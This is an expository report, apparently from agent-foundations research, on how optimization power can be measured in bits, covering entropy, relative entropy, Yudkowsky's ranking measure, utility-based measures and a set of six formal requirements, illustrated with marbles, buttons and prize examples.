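# Measuring optimization power in bits, and whether optimization is lost over causal distance

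## What it means to measure optimization in bits

Some processes push the world into states it would otherwise be unlikely to reach. A person tidying a room does this, and so do thermostats and natural selection. Optimization power is how strongly such a process pushes, and most proposals measure it in bits, the unit of information. The subject belongs mainly to agent foundations, a theoretical branch of AI safety research that tries to describe goal-directed behaviour mathematically, but nearly all of the tools come from information theory.

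A box with 16 slots holds one marble. When someone shakes the box flat on a table, the marble is equally likely to land in any slot. When they turn the box on its side and shake it again, the marble is equally likely to land in any of the four slots on the lower side. Turning the box on its side has halved the number of possibilities twice, from 16 to 8 to 4, which counts as two bits of optimization.

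### Entropy and relative entropy

The slots are the outcomes. A probability distribution gives each outcome a probability, and these add up to 1. Before the tilt, every slot has probability 1/16. After it, four slots each have probability 1/4 and the other twelve have probability 0.

The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many times you must halve it to get 1, so log₂ 16 is 4. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a probability of 1/4 gives two bits and 1/16 gives four. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), an early essay on the subject, gives the example of 20 bits, which correspond to hitting a target of about one in a million.

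Taking the logarithm of a probability such as "one in a million" lets us add the optimization in separate systems instead of multiplying it. Shannon (1948) gave a similar reason for measuring information with logarithms in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory. He argued that people expect two punched cards to hold twice as much as one, although two cards have the square of the number of possible states. The same holds for the marbles. Two boxes have 256 joint arrangements, and tilting both leaves 16. This reduction by a factor of 16 is four bits, or two for each box.

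Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. For a distribution P it is the average number of bits that the outcome carries:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. The marble's entropy is 4 bits before the tilt and 2 bits after it. Altair (2022), in *Introduction to abstract entropy*, explains the quantity through the children's game Guess Who?, in which a player looks for the opponent's card with yes-or-no questions and does best by ruling out half of the cards each time. Finding the marble takes four such questions before the tilt and two after it. When some outcomes are likelier than others, a good question splits the probability in half and not the number of cards, and the average number of questions can fall a long way. A switch that is on in half of all cases has one bit of entropy. A switch that is on in 99% of cases has about 0.08.

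The marble's entropy drops by two bits, one for each halving. But a drop in entropy measures only how much more concentrated the outcomes have become, not how likely those outcomes were to begin with, so it is an inadequate definition of optimization. Suppose the table leans slightly to the north, so that even with the box lying flat, the four northern slots have probability 1/8 each and the other twelve have probability 1/24 each. Tilting the box to the north now hardly seems an achievement, while tilting it to the south works against the lean. Yet entropy falls from 3.79 bits to 2 in both cases.

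Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, tells the two tilts apart. It compares an actual distribution P with a second distribution Q:

D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

Outcomes that P rules out add nothing to the sum. For the marble on the level table, the probability of each of the four remaining slots went from 1/16 to 1/4, a ratio of 4, so D(P||Q) is log₂ 4, or two bits. On the leaning table, the northward tilt doubles the probability of its four slots, which gives one bit, while the southward tilt multiplies the probability of its slots by six, which gives 2.58 bits. When Q is uniform, relative entropy equals the drop in entropy, which is why every method gives two bits for the level table.

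Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same distribution. The order of P and Q matters. Swapping the level-table distributions gives D(Q||P), which is infinite because twelve slots have positive probability under Q but zero under P.

Q is the reference distribution, meaning the probabilities of the outcomes without the optimizer. "Without the optimizer" can mean either before it acted or if it had never acted. The 16 equal chances describe both where the marble was before the tilt and where it would have been if nobody had tilted the box. These agree only because nothing changes in a box left alone on a level table. A room gets dusty when nobody cleans it, so a person who keeps it as clean as it was yesterday has made it much cleaner than it would have been, even though it hasn't changed since yesterday.

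Every such count also covers only some chosen variables. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a switch that could be at 0 or 1 until somebody forces it to 1. This removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, but by the second law of thermodynamics at least as much entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, so total physical entropy does not fall. It makes sense to speak of optimization here only because the person cares about the switch and not about the photon.

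A state has a bit "in" it only in the sense that the state could have been different, and the alternatives need not correspond to any particular part. For example, if a box holds an unknown number of balls, whether that number is even or odd can be a full bit, and removing any one ball flips it. Altair therefore warns against picturing the two bits as something now inside the box.

### Preferences and utilities

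The result is two bits whichever side of the box is down, even if the owner wanted the marble on the opposite side, because the calculation so far does not include a goal. Several of the proposed measures therefore add a description of what the process is aiming for.

The least detailed description of this kind is a preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worst to best without specifying how much better one is than another. Suppose one slot wins nothing, another wins a cup of coffee, and a third wins a bicycle. A player might prefer the bicycle to the coffee and the coffee to nothing. That ordering doesn't specify whether coffee is nearly as good as a bicycle or barely better than nothing.

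A utility function fills that gap by giving each outcome a number. The numbers get their meaning from choices between lotteries, which are gambles with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the standard result that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that adding any constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive constant, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

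Suppose the player's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for coffee and 10 for the bicycle. Doubling them and adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 25. The difference between nothing and coffee grows from 1 to 2, so its size has no meaning on its own. But on both scales it is one tenth of the difference between nothing and the bicycle, and this fraction determines a choice the player makes: they are indifferent between a certain coffee and a one-in-ten chance of the bicycle. Changing the utilities to 0, 1 and 100 would keep the ranking but change the player's behaviour, because they would now give up the coffee for any chance of the bicycle above one in a hundred. Only ratios of utility differences have meaning. The same is true of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

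The most obvious measure of optimization power, the expected utility that a process gains, fails because multiplying all the utilities by a thousand makes the process appear a thousand times as powerful, though nothing in the world has changed. A measure that uses utilities must give the same result after any such rescaling, and this requirement is hard to combine with other reasonable ones.

One could avoid the problem by using rankings alone. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* says that a ranking is enough to score a single result, but that judging a plan with uncertain results takes a utility function. In the marble example, a ranking of the three prizes is not enough to determine whether a sure coffee is better than a one-in-five chance of the bicycle.

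### Causal networks

The marble is one variable, and the hand that tilts the box is right next to it. Most optimization people care about acts through intermediate steps. Describing those steps requires a causal network, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a fixed rule, which may involve chance, for how it depends on its causes.

Take a button, a wire and a lamp. The button is up or down, the wire carries current or does not, and the lamp is on or off. Arrows run from button to wire and from wire to lamp. This network is a Markov chain, a sequence in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the variable just before it. The probability of any combination is then a product of short factors:

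P(button, wire, lamp) = P(button) × P(wire given button) × P(lamp given wire).

If somebody takes charge of the button, only the first factor changes, because copper conducts the same way no matter who is pressing. Much of the later mathematics depends on the assumption that the optimizer is the only part of the network that differs between the reference case and the actual case.

The wire is also the simplest example of a layer, a set of variables whose values, once known, make everything before them irrelevant to everything after them. Someone who knows whether current is flowing learns nothing more about the lamp by looking at the button. A layer may need several variables. If two wires run side by side from the button to the lamp, and either can light it, someone who knows the state of one wire can still learn about the other from the button, so it takes both wires to form a layer.

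Relative entropy can measure how much optimization passes along the chain from the button to the lamp. Suppose that without the optimizer the button is down half of the time, and that a person then holds it down permanently. The probability of "down" rises from 1/2 to 1, which is one bit of relative entropy at the button. If the wire works perfectly and the lamp lights whenever current flows, the probability that the lamp is on also rises from 1/2 to 1, so there is one bit at the lamp too. Now suppose the wire is faulty, so that current flows with probability 3/4 when the button is down and 1/4 when it is up. Holding the button down then raises the probability that the lamp is on from 1/2 to only 3/4. The relative entropy at the lamp is about 0.19 bits, less than a fifth of the one bit at the button.

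### Three questions, and the example of Shannon

People who ask about "the optimization" in a system may be asking how much took place, which system or part did it, or how much of it reaches distant variables. The literature often conflates these questions, but answering one rarely answers the others.

The marble's two bits measure how much optimization occurred but don't identify what produced it, since the hand chose which side would be down and gravity moved the marble. The problem is clearer with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Its possible final positions are far more concentrated than its possible starting positions, so one can count the bits, but it is hard to single out any part of the ball or the valley that does the steering.

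*Optimization*, a reference page by the agent foundations research group Dovetail, distinguishes how much optimization occurs from what causes it. It defines an optimizing system as one whose states move up some ordering over time. If the states are also spread over locations, it may be possible to trace the movement to one region, which is called the optimizer. Counting bits requires a probability measure on the states, which neither definition needs. Dovetail also reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit of time, as power in physics is energy per unit of time. From here on, this report follows Yudkowsky's older use of the phrase to mean the total number of bits, regardless of time.

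How much optimization reaches distant variables depends on the network between the optimizer and its target. According to a theorem about layers, the bits of optimization measured at the lamp can never exceed those measured at the button, though what this limit means is open to dispute.

The attempt to measure optimization in bits reflects a hope that optimization, like information, might turn out to be a single measurable quantity. Before 1948 "information" was a loose word, and it was not obvious that a telegram and a television picture contained amounts of the same thing. Shannon began with three requirements for a measure of uncertainty. It should change continuously with the probabilities. When outcomes are equally likely, it should grow with their number. When a choice is split into two successive choices, the measure for the whole should be the weighted sum of the measures for the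 parts. For example, a choice among outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 can be split into a fair coin toss and, half of the time, a second choice with odds of two to one. Its entropy is 1 bit for the toss plus half of 0.92 bits for the second choice, or about 1.46 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy formula is the only one that meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit.

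Many people would like to have a uniqueness proof of this kind for optimization. But Shannon wrote that his theory did not need the theorem and that the real justification of his definitions would "reside in their implications". One implication was that long messages of N symbols, from a source with entropy H per symbol, can be treated for most purposes as if there were only 2^(HN) of them, so about HN bits are enough to label each one. Another was that ordinary English is roughly 50% redundant. That figure deserved trust because he reached it by several independent methods, one of which was to delete letters from a text and have someone restore them.

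Optimization has nothing comparable yet. According to Dovetail, researchers agree that the concept is central but not on what it is, formally or intuitively. Shannon could treat the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, because a telegraph line has to carry sense and nonsense alike. It is much less clear that a theory of optimization can ignore goals, which may be one reason for the disagreement. Relative entropy does ignore them, so it gives the same two bits whether a passing lorry jolts a marble into one of the four lower slots or somebody puts it there on purpose. Yudkowsky's ranking measure depends on how likely an outcome at least as good would have been without the optimizer, so it cannot be calculated without a preference ordering.

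## Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

Yudkowsky set out the ranking measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It requires a preference ordering over the possible outcomes and a measure over the same outcomes, meaning a rule for how much each one counts. If there are finitely many, you can count each one once. You then divide the total measure of the outcomes ranked at least as high as the one that occurred by the measure of the whole space. A smaller fraction means the process hit a smaller target. The optimization power in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of this fraction.

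*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several measures, gives the example of a process that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so the fraction is 2/8 and the score is two bits. The best outcome would score three bits, the fourth-best would score one, and the worst would score zero because all eight outcomes are at least as good as it.

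Plain counting makes the score depend on how many outcomes are included. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives the example of compressing the human genome by finding the shortest program that prints it. The search is probably no harder if the rules allow programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one, because the good programs are all short. But each extra bit of permitted length doubles the number of programs, so the larger limit adds about 72 billion bits to the score.

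The usual remedy is to weight the outcomes by a reference distribution, which Yudkowsky's post also has in mind when it mentions a prior measure of "the unoptimized probabilities". The score of an outcome x is then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the reference probability. Two bits now means that without the optimizer there was a one-in-four chance of doing this well. Choosing the reference distribution is a hard problem of its own.

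The marble on the leaning table shows how this differs from relative entropy. With the box lying flat, the marble had a one-in-six chance of landing in the southern row. Suppose the owner wants it there and doesn't care where it lands otherwise. Tilting the box south then scores log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, the same as the relative entropy. If the owner wants the marble in the northern row instead, the same tilt scores zero, while the relative entropy doesn't change. Because the formula uses only the ordering of outcomes, rescaling a utility function doesn't change the result.

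### Uncertain results and repeated runs

An action may lead to several outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by its expected OP, which is the average of OP(x) weighted by the probability of each outcome x under that action.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applies this measure to a simplified Rubik's cube with eight equally likely states. Six tie for last place, one is better, and one is best. A solver that always reaches the best state scores three bits. Another solver reaches the second-best state, which scores two bits, with probability p and the best state otherwise, so its expected score is 3 − p bits. Someone who watches it finish second best twice and best once will calculate an average of 7/3 bits, but they may have seen an unlucky run. The commenter therefore distinguishes the optimization pressure a process exerted on one occasion from its optimization power,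 which is the expected value of that pressure.

Without that distinction, running the first solver on two independent puzzles would double its power to six bits, because the scores add. Six bits is a reasonable total for the work done but an odd description of the machine, which has not become any stronger.

The expected score has two other peculiarities. A process that picks one of eight ranked outcomes at random averages 1.09 bits, so an average of about one bit is no sign of optimization. An even chance of the best or the fourth-best outcome averages two bits, the same as the second best for certain, but we can't tell from the ranking alone whether these are equally good. Averaging the bits treats them as utilities, so the average can go up while the expected utility goes down. For plans with uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky suggested asking instead how improbably high the plan's expected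 utility is among all possible plans.

### Continuous outcomes

*Mathematical measures of optimization power* (2012), by Altair, restates the ranking measure for cases where there may be infinitely many outcomes. It orders the possible states of the world by preference, then integrates the reference probability from the achieved state up to the best one. This works even if every single state has probability zero, because the range above the achieved state usually has positive probability.

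Suppose a player slides a coin along a one-metre board towards a line at the far end, and that without any skill the coin would be equally likely to stop anywhere on the board. Stopping within 50 cm of the line scores one bit, and each halving of the distance adds another. Stopping within 25 cm therefore scores two bits, within 1 cm scores 6.6, and within 1 mm scores about ten. Ranking the stopping points by the square of their distance from the line would give the same scores, because their order would be the same.

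Altair later measured the optimization between two states as the difference between their scores. Moving the coin from 50 cm to 25 cm is one bit of optimization, and so is moving it from 2 mm to 1 mm. The difference is negative if the coin slips back, although the score of a single state is never negative.

If the coin stops exactly on the line, the reference probability of doing at least as well is zero and the score is infinite. Altair accepts this result, since under this reference distribution an exact hit would be infinitely surprising. An infinite score causes little trouble in practice, because a player with a millimetre ruler can't tell an exact hit from a near one and will never record more than about ten bits. Averages are more of a problem, because a player who has a one-in-a-million chance of an exact hit, and otherwise leaves the coin at the start, has an infinite expected score.

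When the best outcome has a positive reference probability, that probability limits how many bits an optimizer can score. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI that wants only to prevent a coin from landing heads on its next flip. The AI can't score more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a shell of power collectors around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

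The score also depends on when the outcome is measured. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* (2024) points out that the end time is a free choice. For a process with a fixed number of steps, the last step is a natural choice. If the process never ends, one needs some way to combine the rankings of all the states along its path.

### Negentropy relative to a preference ordering

Yudkowsky describes the score as the negentropy of a system "relative to a preference ordering". Negentropy is the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum. With eight equally likely outcomes the maximum is three bits. Someone who learns only that the outcome is at least as good as the second best still has two possibilities left, which is one bit of entropy. The shortfall is two bits, the same as the score. (If the outcomes are not equally likely, the score is the relative entropy between the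 reference distribution restricted to the outcomes that are at least as good and the full reference distribution.)

This kind of entropy can fall while thermodynamic entropy rises. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, and somebody forces it to 1. Before the operation, the switch could be in either position, so there were two possibilities. The operation emits a waste photon, and if the photon could be in either of two states, there are still two possibilities afterwards. A real device would waste more heat and leave many more possibilities. But the world is saved whichever state the photon is in, so the probability that it is saved has risen from 1/2 to 1. If the ordering ranks outcomes only by whether the world is saved, this is one bit of optimization.

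If the person cared as much about the photon's exact state as about the switch, they would only have exchanged uncertainty about one for uncertainty about the other. Yudkowsky argues that the second law of thermodynamics would prevent people from ever optimizing anything if their preferences didn't separate the variables they care about from everything else.

### Bits as evidence of an optimizer

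A high score means the outcome would be very surprising if there were no optimizer. Yudkowsky concludes that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for optimizers. A commenter objects that this looks like the fallacy behind p-values, which is to treat the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one as a measure of the evidence. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer compared with how probable it is without one. Suppose we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits. A ten-bit outcome is then evidence that no optimizer was present, even though the chance of doing at least that well by luck is only 1/1024. The commenter is right about the inference, but bits can still describe how good a result was.

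Another danger is choosing the preference ordering after the fact. If a coin lands in some random-looking sequence over 30 flips, one can always suppose that a mind wanted exactly that sequence, which then scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about what a mind wants, and how powerful it is, should shorten the total description of what happens. Specifying a random sequence as the goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips, so it saves nothing. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is already a short description, and mentioning a goal doesn't make it shorter. He thinks talk of optimization is useful when people can predict a narrow final result but not the steps that lead to it.

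### Difficulty and resources

Many early objections came from people who expected the score to reflect how hard an outcome is to find. One commenter compared an optimizer that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a range. If both landscapes are the same size and a random choice is equally likely to hit either target, the two optimizers get the same score, although the second seems more powerful. Yudkowsky replied that difficulty depends on who is searching and how, and that he was not trying to describe the landscape relative to any particular search method.

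To show where the opposite view leads, he mentioned a recent program that plays provably correct checkers. If easy solutions needed no optimization power, playing checkers would need none, since a computer can now do it as deterministically as water running downhill. Some readers took this as his actual opinion. He then explained that he considered the program an optimizer, whether or not it is deterministic, and the most powerful one possible for checkers from the standard starting position, though perhaps not the most efficient.

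Another commenter proposed a harder comparison, between two tasks. The first is to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output an MP3 file of a pleasant song, which has far more solutions and so scores lower. Yet the first task takes only a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that people find it easy because they see the short program immediately. A searcher who could only try random strings and ask a black box whether they passed would find it harder than the song. He therefore treats impressiveness to humans as a more complicated quantity that should be built on top of optimization power. For example, humans count writing Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, as a single achievement, although the program has to optimize every game separately.

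This defence keeps the measure consistent, but many people wanted the measure to reflect how hard a problem is to solve, and it doesn't. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) notes that one can set up a subtraction problem and a hard logic problem so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either. Solving either then scores the same number of bits, although a pocket calculator can subtract and nobody knows an efficient general method for the logic problem.

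In the same discussion, one participant complained that exhaustive search, a "brain-dead algorithm" that tries every possibility in turn, would get full marks. Another replied that the score depends on the outcome achieved, so an AI that someone will destroy in a year scores zero if it spends that year searching and produces nothing. The critic largely accepted this, but pointed out that ten minutes of exhaustive search would get a different score from ten years of it. The score therefore describes a particular system with its hardware, energy and time, not an algorithm in the abstract. It also depends on luck and position. In an example from the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account has more optimization power than Einstein.

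The score also doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another. *How to measure optimisation power* raises the concern that an AI's solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but barely better. In reply, a commenter describes a problem in which solutions have values between 0 and 1 and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01. On this view, the measure is working correctly, and the problem leaves little room for improvement.

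### An amount or a definition

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco, so pressing the first scores far more bits. The same reader hesitates to credit someone who is maximally happy watching television at home all day with great optimization power, even though that person has reached the top of their own ranking.

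Both cases are strongest when every possible world counts equally. If, without the optimizer, somebody would have pressed one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores one bit and the taco scores zero. If the television viewer would have ended up on the sofa half of the time anyway, they score at most one bit. Somebody who is content with anything scores zero, because all outcomes tie. The reader anticipated this change of reference distribution and remarked that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, which a suitable distribution could reflect. But they thought finding a distribution that makes difficult things improbable was basically the whole problem.

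Altair replies that Yudkowsky's formula measures optimization but does not define it. Like Dovetail, he defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up an ordering, so the bits only measure how much of it happened. He compares them to length, which measures how much of an object there is and is zero where there is no object, though nobody defines an object as a thing that has length. He also regards optimization as something a whole system does. In the buttons example, that system would include whatever machinery connects the first button to the best possible world.

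The reader was not convinced by the comparison, because length seems to be a property of the object while probabilities depend on what somebody knows. Another participant had worried that nothing would surprise a person who knew everything, and so nothing would be an optimizer to them. A further comment answers this with the example of a room-tidying robot. Its builder gives the room only a 1/2048 chance of being tidy without the robot. When the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, even if the builder was certain it would succeed. The score increases if the builder becomes more certain that the room would otherwise be untidy. Anyone who distrusts imagined alternatives can set up the same messy room twice, once with the robot and once without it.

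Altair's distinction matters most when a capable optimizer has an even better substitute. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a good Go player is thinking hard about how to win. The player doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind them and will take over if they die or start to play badly. Removing the player would make their side more likely to win. If we define an optimizer as something whose goal is better achieved with it than without it, the player is not optimizing to win, which is absurd.

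The low score is reasonable as an amount, however. If the master would win 99% of the time, a win by the player scores about 0.015 bits, and the player's presence added almost nothing to their side's chances. One commenter defends the definition by arguing that a player who cared only about their side winning should have let the master play, so staying at the board was a failure of optimization. But the player doesn't know the master is there, and the commenter admits that such mistaken beliefs are hard to account for.

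## Measures based on utility, and why their requirements conflict

The ranking measure gives an optimizer the same score whether the outcomes it missed were slightly better or vastly better, as long as they were equally probable. In *Mathematical measures of optimization power*, Altair compares two optimizers that reach outcomes of equal utility, each with the same reference probability of a better outcome. They get the same score even if the second missed far better outcomes than the first did, or avoided far worse ones.

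The size of an improvement depends on the utility function. In the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, a commenter compares playing the stock market to maximize dollars with playing to maximize the logarithm of dollars. Both goals rank all definite results in the same order, so the ranking measure gives each result the same score under either goal. But the goals rank gambles differently, and they differ on which results are only "a tiny bit better" than others. Under the logarithmic goal, going from one million dollars to two million is worth the same as going from one dollar to two.

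A ranking also isn't enough to choose between gambles, such as a sure coffee and a chance of the bicycle. A measure based on utility could use the gaps in utility between outcomes, but it would have to give the same result when someone rescales the utilities.

### The growth rate of expected utility

Altair's 2012 attempt treats optimization as a continuous process. An optimizer's actions shift the probabilities of different futures, which changes expected utility (EU). He wanted a measure that is positive when EU rises and negative when it falls. He also wanted constant positive optimization power to mean that EU grows exponentially, because optimizers tend to use their gains to make further gains.

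The rate of change EU′ has the right sign, but if it is constant, EU grows only in a straight line. Dividing by EU gives exponential growth, but the result is positive when EU is negative and falling. Altair therefore tentatively suggested

OP = EU′ / |EU|.

This is a growth rate. If EU is 10 and rises by 1 per hour, the optimization power is 0.1 per hour. Multiplying all utilities by a thousand changes neither the preferences nor this rate. Adding 90 to every utility also preserves the preferences, but it raises EU to 100 and reduces the optimization power to 0.01 per hour. Subtracting 10 instead makes EU zero and the optimization power infinite.

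Altair saw that his formula needs a natural zero and argued that a situation where the optimizer has no resources might have zero utility, since the optimizer can't do anything. A commenter objected that this confuses how good the world is with the means of making it better later. The same commenter thought that expected utility could grow exponentially only if the optimizer became more powerful, so constant power should produce slower growth. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) describes the attempt as promising but inconclusive, which seems fair because the formula handles only one of the two kinds of rescaling.

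### A utility-weighted ranking

In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried to add utilities to the ranking measure. Instead of the reference probability of doing at least as well as x, their version uses the share of the reference expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x, counting utility from the worst outcome upwards. If Q is the reference distribution and w is the worst outcome, the score of x is

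−log₂ [ Σ Q(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over outcomes y at least as good as x, divided by the same sum over all outcomes ].

Subtracting u(w) cancels any constant added to the utilities, and the division cancels any multiplier, so neither change affects the score.

They wanted the second-best of three outcomes to score more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst, but their formula always gives it a score of zero. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the other two always account for all of the utility. The formula also gives the best outcome a higher score when it is a smaller improvement on the second-best. Suppose nothing, coffee and a bicycle are equally likely and have utilities 0, 1 and 10. The bicycle accounts for 10/11 of the utility, so winning it scores only 0.14 bits. If coffee had a utility of 9 instead, winning the bicycle would score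 0.93 bits.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel rejected the measure for a different reason, its sensitivity to the worst outcome. Suppose someone adds to the list of outcomes a disaster with utility −1000 that has probability zero with or without the optimizer. They argue that such an outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, because nearly all the utility above the minimum then comes from avoiding the disaster, which was guaranteed anyway.

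The disaster does affect the score, as they say, but it raises the score instead of pushing it to zero. Nothing, coffee and the bicycle are now worth 1000, 1001 and 1010 above the minimum, so the bicycle accounts for about a third of the total and scores 1.58 bits. This is more than ten times its previous score, and almost exactly what the ranking measure would give. The worse the imaginary disaster is, the less the differences between the real prizes affect the score. An impossible outcome shouldn't change the score at all, so their objection still stands.

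### Utility as description length

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility with bits by way of codes. An efficient code uses short labels for common outcomes, as Morse code uses a single dot for E and four symbols for Q. If a model M assigns outcome x the probability M(x), the best code for that model labels x with log₂(1/M(x)) bits. (This needn't be a whole number, because one can encode many outcomes together.)

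Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is the same as shortening the world's description in a suitable code. For example, if a code gives short labels to states of the world that contain a house and long labels to states that contain only piles of timber, building a house shortens the world's label.

To find the code for a given utility function, we give each outcome a probability that doubles with every extra unit of utility:

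M(x) = 2^u(x) / Z,

where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all outcomes y, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The label for x then has a length of

log₂(1/M(x)) = log₂ Z − u(x).

If the actual distribution is P, the average label length is log₂ Z − E_P(u), where E_P(u) is the expected utility under P. Z doesn't depend on what the optimizer does, so each unit of expected utility gained shortens the average label by one bit. Maximizing expected utility therefore minimizes the average label length.

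With utilities of 0, 1 and 10 for the three prizes, Z is 1 + 2 + 1024 = 1027. The label for nothing is about ten bits long, the label for coffee about nine, and the label for the bicycle almost zero. Going from nothing to the bicycle saves ten bits, which is the difference in utility. If we double the utilities, the same change saves 20 bits. Wentworth himself points out that every positive multiple of the utility function gives another valid code for the same preferences. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel conclude that the equivalence is exact but doesn't provide a useful measure of optimization power, because its "bits" are really units of utility.

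Wentworth's main interest was in what the equivalence says about goals. The average length splits into two parts:

average length = H(P) + D(P||M).

The first part is the entropy of the actual outcomes, and the second is how far their distribution is from the model M. If the optimizer can't change the entropy, it can only make the world look more like M. M describes what the optimizer is aiming for, whereas a reference distribution describes what would happen without the optimizer.

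Wentworth argues that we can always set up the problem so that the entropy is fixed. For example, if someone chooses whether a coin or a die will determine a result, we can assume that both land every time and include both in the description. The total entropy is then the same whichever they choose. Without such a constraint, the optimizer should not try to reproduce M. As a commenter notes, an optimizer that could impose any distribution would make the best outcome certain, reducing the entropy to zero.

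Daniel Kokotajlo asked in the comments how this could work for goals without an upper limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, when a description can't be shorter than zero bits. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before anyone optimizes it, so optimization can save more bits. For an infinite range of outcomes, Wentworth takes a limit in which every label becomes infinitely long but the difference in length between any two stays finite, so, as before, only differences in utility are meaningful.

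Another commenter imagines a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who dislikes a quarter of its possible states, chosen without any pattern. Picking out one of the states they like takes 99.58 bits, so satisfying them saves only 0.42 bits, however strongly they feel. Wentworth considers this desirable, because such a person has a very large target and satisfying them leaves plenty of room for other people's goals. But the 0.42 bits comes from the ranking measure. In Wentworth's code, going from a disliked state to a liked one shortens the label by the difference in utility, which can be any number of bits depending on the scale. The discussion therefore switches between two quantities, and only the ranking measure, which ignores the size of utilities, has a fixed unit.

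MacDermott notes that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had already used the same construction. In Friston's theory of active inference, a probability distribution represents an agent's preferences over outcomes, and Friston often builds it by exponentiating a utility function.

### Six requirements

After these failures, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, asked what a measure based on utility should do in general. Let OP(Q, P, u) be the optimization power of changing the reference distribution Q into the actual distribution P, for someone with utility function u. For simplicity, they assumed a finite number of outcomes. They wanted the following to hold for all distributions and utility functions:

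1. **Continuity.** Small changes in Q, P or u produce only small changes in OP.
2. **Invariance under positive scaling.** OP(Q, P, αu) = OP(Q, P, u) for every α > 0.
3. **Invariance under translation.** OP(Q, P, u + β) = OP(Q, P, u) for every number β.
4. **Zero for unchanged expected utility.** OP(Q, P, u) = 0 whenever E_P(u) = E_Q(u).
5. **Strict monotonicity.** OP(Q, P, u) > OP(Q, P′, u) whenever E_P(u) > E_P′(u).
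6. **Convex-linearity.** OP(Q, λP + (1 − λ)P′, u) = λOP(Q, P, u) + (1 − λ)OP(Q, P′, u) for every λ between 0 and 1.

The fourth and fifth requirements together make OP positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. The sixth means that if someone tosses a coin to decide between two plans, the score is the average of the two plans' scores. We can therefore score single outcomes and then average them, just as entropy is the average of the bits that single outcomes carry.

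The ranking measure meets the second, third and sixth requirements and fails the other three. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the reference distribution and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits. An even chance of the best or the worst outcome has an expected utility of 2 but an average score of half of log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. Leaving the reference distribution unchanged gives an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. The ranking measure therefore puts these three options in the reverse of their order by expected utility.

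It isn't continuous either. If the middle outcome's utility rises from 3 to 3.99, the best outcome still scores 1.58 bits. When it reaches 4, the two outcomes tie and the score drops to 0.58. The utility-weighted version fails the same three requirements. It assigns zero bits to getting the middle outcome for certain and 0.40 to the gamble.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested measuring optimization by how likely the reference distribution is to produce a utility at least as high as the new expected utility. If utility is normally distributed and the optimizer raises its expected value by one standard deviation, the score is about 2.7 bits. This measure agrees with Yudkowsky's only when the result is certain, although another commenter replied that the two are the same. In the example with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the suggested measure doesn't put the three options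 in the wrong order, but it gives them all the same score, 0.58 bits, because each expected utility is above 0 and no higher than 3.

### Why the six requirements lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's Proposition 1 states that a measure meets all six requirements if and only if it is the expectation of a normalized version of the utility function. That is, it must have the form

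OP(Q, P, u) = (E_P(u) − E_Q(u)) / s,

where s is a positive unit of utility. The unit may depend on the reference distribution and the utility function, as long as it varies continuously, doubles when the utilities double, and doesn't change when someone adds a constant to them.

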